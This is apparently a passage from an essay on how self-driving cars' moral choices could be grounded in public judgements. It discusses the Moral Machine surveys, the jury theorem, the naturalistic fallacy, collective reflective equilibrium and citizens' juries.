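With the shared bias, the crowd can never do better than 75%, because it gets nearly all of the misleading dilemmas wrong. A shared bias also persists when a program averages weights instead of counting votes. If each person's weight on number is the correct weight plus a shared bias plus an individual error, averaging removes the individual errors but leaves the bias unchanged.

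Conitzer and colleagues claim only that idiosyncratic mistakes cancel out when judgements are pooled. But many moral mistakes have been widely shared. Savulescu and colleagues give the examples of past beliefs about the subordinate role of women and the treatment of heretics, some of which were once almost universal. A survey's format can also bias everyone's answers in the same direction. Jaques objects that the Moral Machine often tells visitors nothing about the people involved except features such as homelessness or body size, which encourages visitors to treat those features as relevant.

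The preference for saving more lives appears in every country the Moral Machine team studied. Savulescu and colleagues treat agreement across cultures as support for an intuition, unless someone has shown that the intuition comes from bias. That is reasonable, but results from 130 countries are far from 130 independent pieces of evidence when all the respondents answered the same website's questions. The medium can also shift many answers at once. For example, far more people pushed the man off the footbridge in virtual reality than endorsed doing so on paper.

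Researchers also can't measure p for moral judgements. They can check whether jurors are right about a defendant's blood type, but to check whether people are right about the running case, they would already need to know the correct answer. Someone who thinks there is no correct answer can't use the theorem and has to defend aggregation on grounds of fairness.

### Whose views count, and how

Pooling judgements can also be defended as fair, whether or not anyone's judgement is right. If people disagree about how self-driving cars should behave, perhaps each of them deserves an equal say. But the effects of averaging on minorities, and the incentive it gives people to exaggerate, cast some doubt on whether it gives them an equal say.

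Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, make a more general objection, which they credit to earlier work by Seth Baum, a different author. A designer who turns to the public to avoid taking sides in ethics still has to make ethical choices about who has a say, how to measure their views and which procedure to use. They argue that moving from theory to surveys shifts the moral decision into those choices and can make it harder to see.

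The method of pooling judgements can change who is saved. In the running case with the three voters described earlier, averaging the weights saves the three people on red, while taking the median of each weight saves the two on green. The choice of question matters too, since Bonnefon and colleagues got different answers when they asked about morality, buying and the law. The choice of respondents also matters, because a survey of car owners might favour passengers, and surveys leave out small children, who are also at risk of being run over.

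Baum and Slavkovik distinguish social aggregation, which combines people's views, from moral aggregation, which combines the considerations for and against an option, such as benefits to some people and losses to others. This is close to the distinction between summing across judges and counting lives within a choice. They think social aggregation can't replace moral aggregation. In the running case, someone has to weigh three lives against two and a red light. If the designer doesn't, that judgement is left to a million website visitors who each spent a few seconds on it.

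They also discuss Amartya Sen's condition that some matters be left to individuals. A phone that filters images could follow its owner's moral views, however unusual. This works much less well for a car, which can kill people who never agreed to its owner's settings. Savulescu and colleagues reject letting owners program their own cars, because of the social dilemma that Bonnefon and colleagues described.

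None of this makes aggregation worse than the alternatives, since a company that appoints three ethicists, for example, has also decided whose views count. Baum and Slavkovik want designers to state the moral assumptions behind social aggregation and keep them open to challenge, not to abandon it.

### From preferences to obligations

Even a perfect survey, with its answers fairly combined, would show only what people prefer. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (a different Kim from the one who modelled group norms) object that these preferences imply nothing about what a machine ought to do. They compare the inference to arguing that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest. Philosophers call this deriving an "ought" from an "is", or the naturalistic fallacy.

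A supporter of aggregation can repair the logic by adding a premise that machines ought to reflect people's observed values. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker reply that this premise is plainly false, since people cheat, and whole societies have practised slavery. The designer could leave out such preferences, as the Moral Machine team did by never asking about race, but leaving them out is an ethical judgement that didn't come from the survey. Kim and colleagues think this is bad anthropology, because it hides real prejudice, and bad ethics, because the remaining preferences go unexamined.

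The objection defeats the view that a majority makes an act right. It has less force against the argument from fairness, which already has an "ought" among its premises. Someone who believes that people ought to govern shared risks together may conclude that a car should follow even a mistaken public decision. This is a familiar view about laws, but anyone who applies it to cars would still have to explain why a website's averages should have the authority of a law.

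Kim, Donaldson and Hooker want to test a proposed action together with the agent's reasons for it. For a car, the agent is the designer. They give three tests, and an action must pass all of them:

- Generalization. The designer must be able to believe that the reasons would still hold if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. An ambulance that used its siren on every trip would fail if drivers would start to ignore sirens once all ambulances did this.
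- Autonomy. The action must not be one that the designer has to regard as incompatible with another person's ethical plans, unless that person has given informed consent. Killing someone is an extreme example.
- Utility. The action must produce at least as much expected benefit as any available alternative that passes the other two tests.

Surveys supply facts for these tests. For example, whether a car may push into traffic without waiting for a gap depends partly on whether local drivers expect it. The number of lives an action saves counts only in the utility test, so saving more people cannot make up for failing the autonomy test.

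In one of their examples, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows close behind. Braking might cause a crash, but not braking is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian. The driver must brake, because that is the only action consistent with everyone's plans. Their test requires only that the following car could possibly avoid a collision, however unlikely that is. The same reasoning would apparently require the driver to brake even if braking would very probably kill five people in the car behind. They leave several complications to other work, but a rule this insensitive to probability would need a strong defence.

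The tests also do not settle the running case. Staying will certainly kill three people and swerving will certainly kill two, and all five have plans that require being alive. Both options fail the autonomy test, so the utility test has no options left to compare. The designer needs another principle for choosing between wrongs, and counting lives is an obvious candidate.

The Moral Machine team never claimed that a preference's popularity was enough to justify a policy. Awad and colleagues offer the preferences for sparing humans, larger groups and the young as "building blocks" for discussion, "even if they are not ultimately endorsed by policymakers" (quoted in Savulescu and colleagues). Savulescu and colleagues question whether these three should be chosen for their strength. In the countries the team grouped as Eastern, the preference for sparing the lawful was stronger than the one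 for sparing the young. People might well also have shown a strong preference for their own ethnic group if they had been asked.

Other critics are harsher. The philosopher John Harris, quoted by Savulescu and colleagues, called the Moral Machine work "useless". The philosopher Hubert Etienne considers the approach incompatible with a moral investigation. In the abstract of a talk, *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, he also calls theories of computational social choice a great danger to democracies. Rigley (2022), in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, a summary of Etienne's paper, describes the data as a record of "fickle, contradictory, and error-prone moral compasses". The warning about democracy is fair if a manufacturer treats a survey as a substitute for legislation, but much less convincing if legislators debate the survey and remain free to reject it.

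Designers also have a practical reason to find out what people will accept, whether or not those people are right. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan point out in *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem* that people can refuse to use a machine if they disapprove of its ethics.

### Treating judgements as evidence

A designer can treat people's judgements as evidence that may be misleading, a middle course between obeying the public and ignoring it. Savulescu and colleagues develop this into a procedure they call collective reflective equilibrium in practice. It adapts an idea from Rawls, in which a person revises judgements about cases and general principles in light of each other until they fit together.

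Their version has three main stages:

1. Screen the public's answers. Researchers look for effects of wording, order and mood, check that the sample is representative, and compare what people say with what they do.
2. Test the surviving judgements against ethical theories and principles. A judgement gains support when several theories agree with it, and drops out when all or most reasonable theories reject it.
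3. Deliberate. Citizens' juries discuss the issue first, and policymakers with relevant expertise then draw up a policy, which goes through the normal democratic process.

Policymakers using this procedure leave the theories as they are and look for a policy that is acceptable under many of them. Rawls's method, by contrast, is meant to find the correct theory.

Savulescu and colleagues give several reasons for keeping the public involved. Ethical theories rest partly on intuitions, and if the public has no say, those will be the intuitions of a few philosophers with unusual lives. Philosophers are also subject to framing effects. And in a democracy, public support counts in favour of a policy, though it doesn't always settle the matter. This partly answers the objection that an "ought" can't be derived from an "is", because an intuition can be a reason to think an act is right without making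 it right, much as an observation can support a theory without making it true.

The preference for saving more lives does well under this procedure because the public holds it strongly and both utilitarianism and contractualism support it. Savulescu and colleagues describe a separate study in which 107 of 109 participants chose to save five lives over one, and the other two chose to toss a coin. They conclude that there is a strong case for letting concern for numbers shape policy.

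This is a sensible verdict on a choice between one life and five when nothing else differs. But it leaves the running case open, since it doesn't settle how many lives should outweigh a traffic light. The count of theories also depends on how the policymakers divide them. If they listed Leben's maximin as a separate theory, or split Kantian ethics into several versions, giving weight to the number of lives would have less support, even though the arguments were the same.

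The screening stage requires moral judgement as well. Savulescu and colleagues want to correct surveys with evidence of how people behave. In one survey, fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of women who receive that diagnosis do. By this standard, people's reluctance to buy a car that would sacrifice them should count against their stated support for saving more lives. Savulescu and colleagues instead treat this reluctance as free riding, which the government should overcome with incentives or even coercion. That may well be right, but it means deciding which behaviour reflects people's values and which reflects only self-interest.

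### Deliberating before a vote

Another option is to have people discuss the question before they vote. A citizens' jury could hear from engineers, learn how rare these accidents are, and consider Jaques's question about who would bear the risk. Its members would also hear objections that a website visitor never sees, and then vote on a policy for all cars. This could correct a mistake that respondents share, which adding more respondents cannot do.

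The jury theorem requires independent judges, however, and people who have spent a weekend talking in the same room are no longer independent. One confident speaker can mislead all of them. Organisers could reduce this risk by running several juries that have no contact with one another and comparing the results.

Deliberation probably also changes how much weight people give to the number of lives at stake. In Frank and colleagues' online studies, an extra passenger mattered more to people who answered slowly. Research that Keshmirian and colleagues set out to repeat with language models found that human groups are more willing than individuals to accept harming one person for the greater good. A jury might therefore give more weight to the number of lives than a quick survey would. Supporters of counting lives will attribute the difference to clearer thinking, while critics will say that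 discussion weakened a proper reluctance to kill.

### When the public and a theory disagree

The positions differ most clearly when public opinion conflicts with a moral theory. For example, most people might want a car to swerve onto the sidewalk, killing one person to save five in the road, while a deontological theory forbids it. Or a utilitarian theory might require a car to sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians, while most people oppose such a rule.

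| Position | The public favours numbers, a theory forbids the act | A theory favours numbers, the public opposes the act |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the combined judgements | Kill the one | Protect the passenger |
| Follow the theory | Spare the one | Sacrifice the passenger |
| Collective reflective equilibrium | Probably kill the one, if most other theories side with the public | Sacrifice the passenger if the main theories agree, otherwise unclear |
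| Deliberate, then vote | Depends on whether the objection persuades people | Depends on whether the case for numbers persuades people |

Savulescu and colleagues admit they have no ready method for cases where some theories support a widespread intuition and others do not. They suggest that policymakers could give more weight to theories that better reflect the public's views. But public opinion would then count twice, once directly and once through the theories, and a theory that conflicts with it would rarely prevail.

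A procedure that lets a constraint lose whenever enough theories and voters oppose it has a serious problem, because it treats the constraint as one more consideration to be weighed. A right not to be killed for the benefit of others is supposed to hold even when the others are numerous and popular. Designers who believe in the constraint would have to give it a veto before any counting, as the German clause does for age and gender. They would then need to defend the veto with an argument, because the survey results would go against it.

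In the passenger case, a designer who overrules the public may not save more lives. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that a utilitarian rule could discourage people from buying self-driving cars. A utilitarian who expected this would have a good reason to sell cars that protect their passengers, at least until buyers were willing to accept cars that would sacrifice passengers to save more people.
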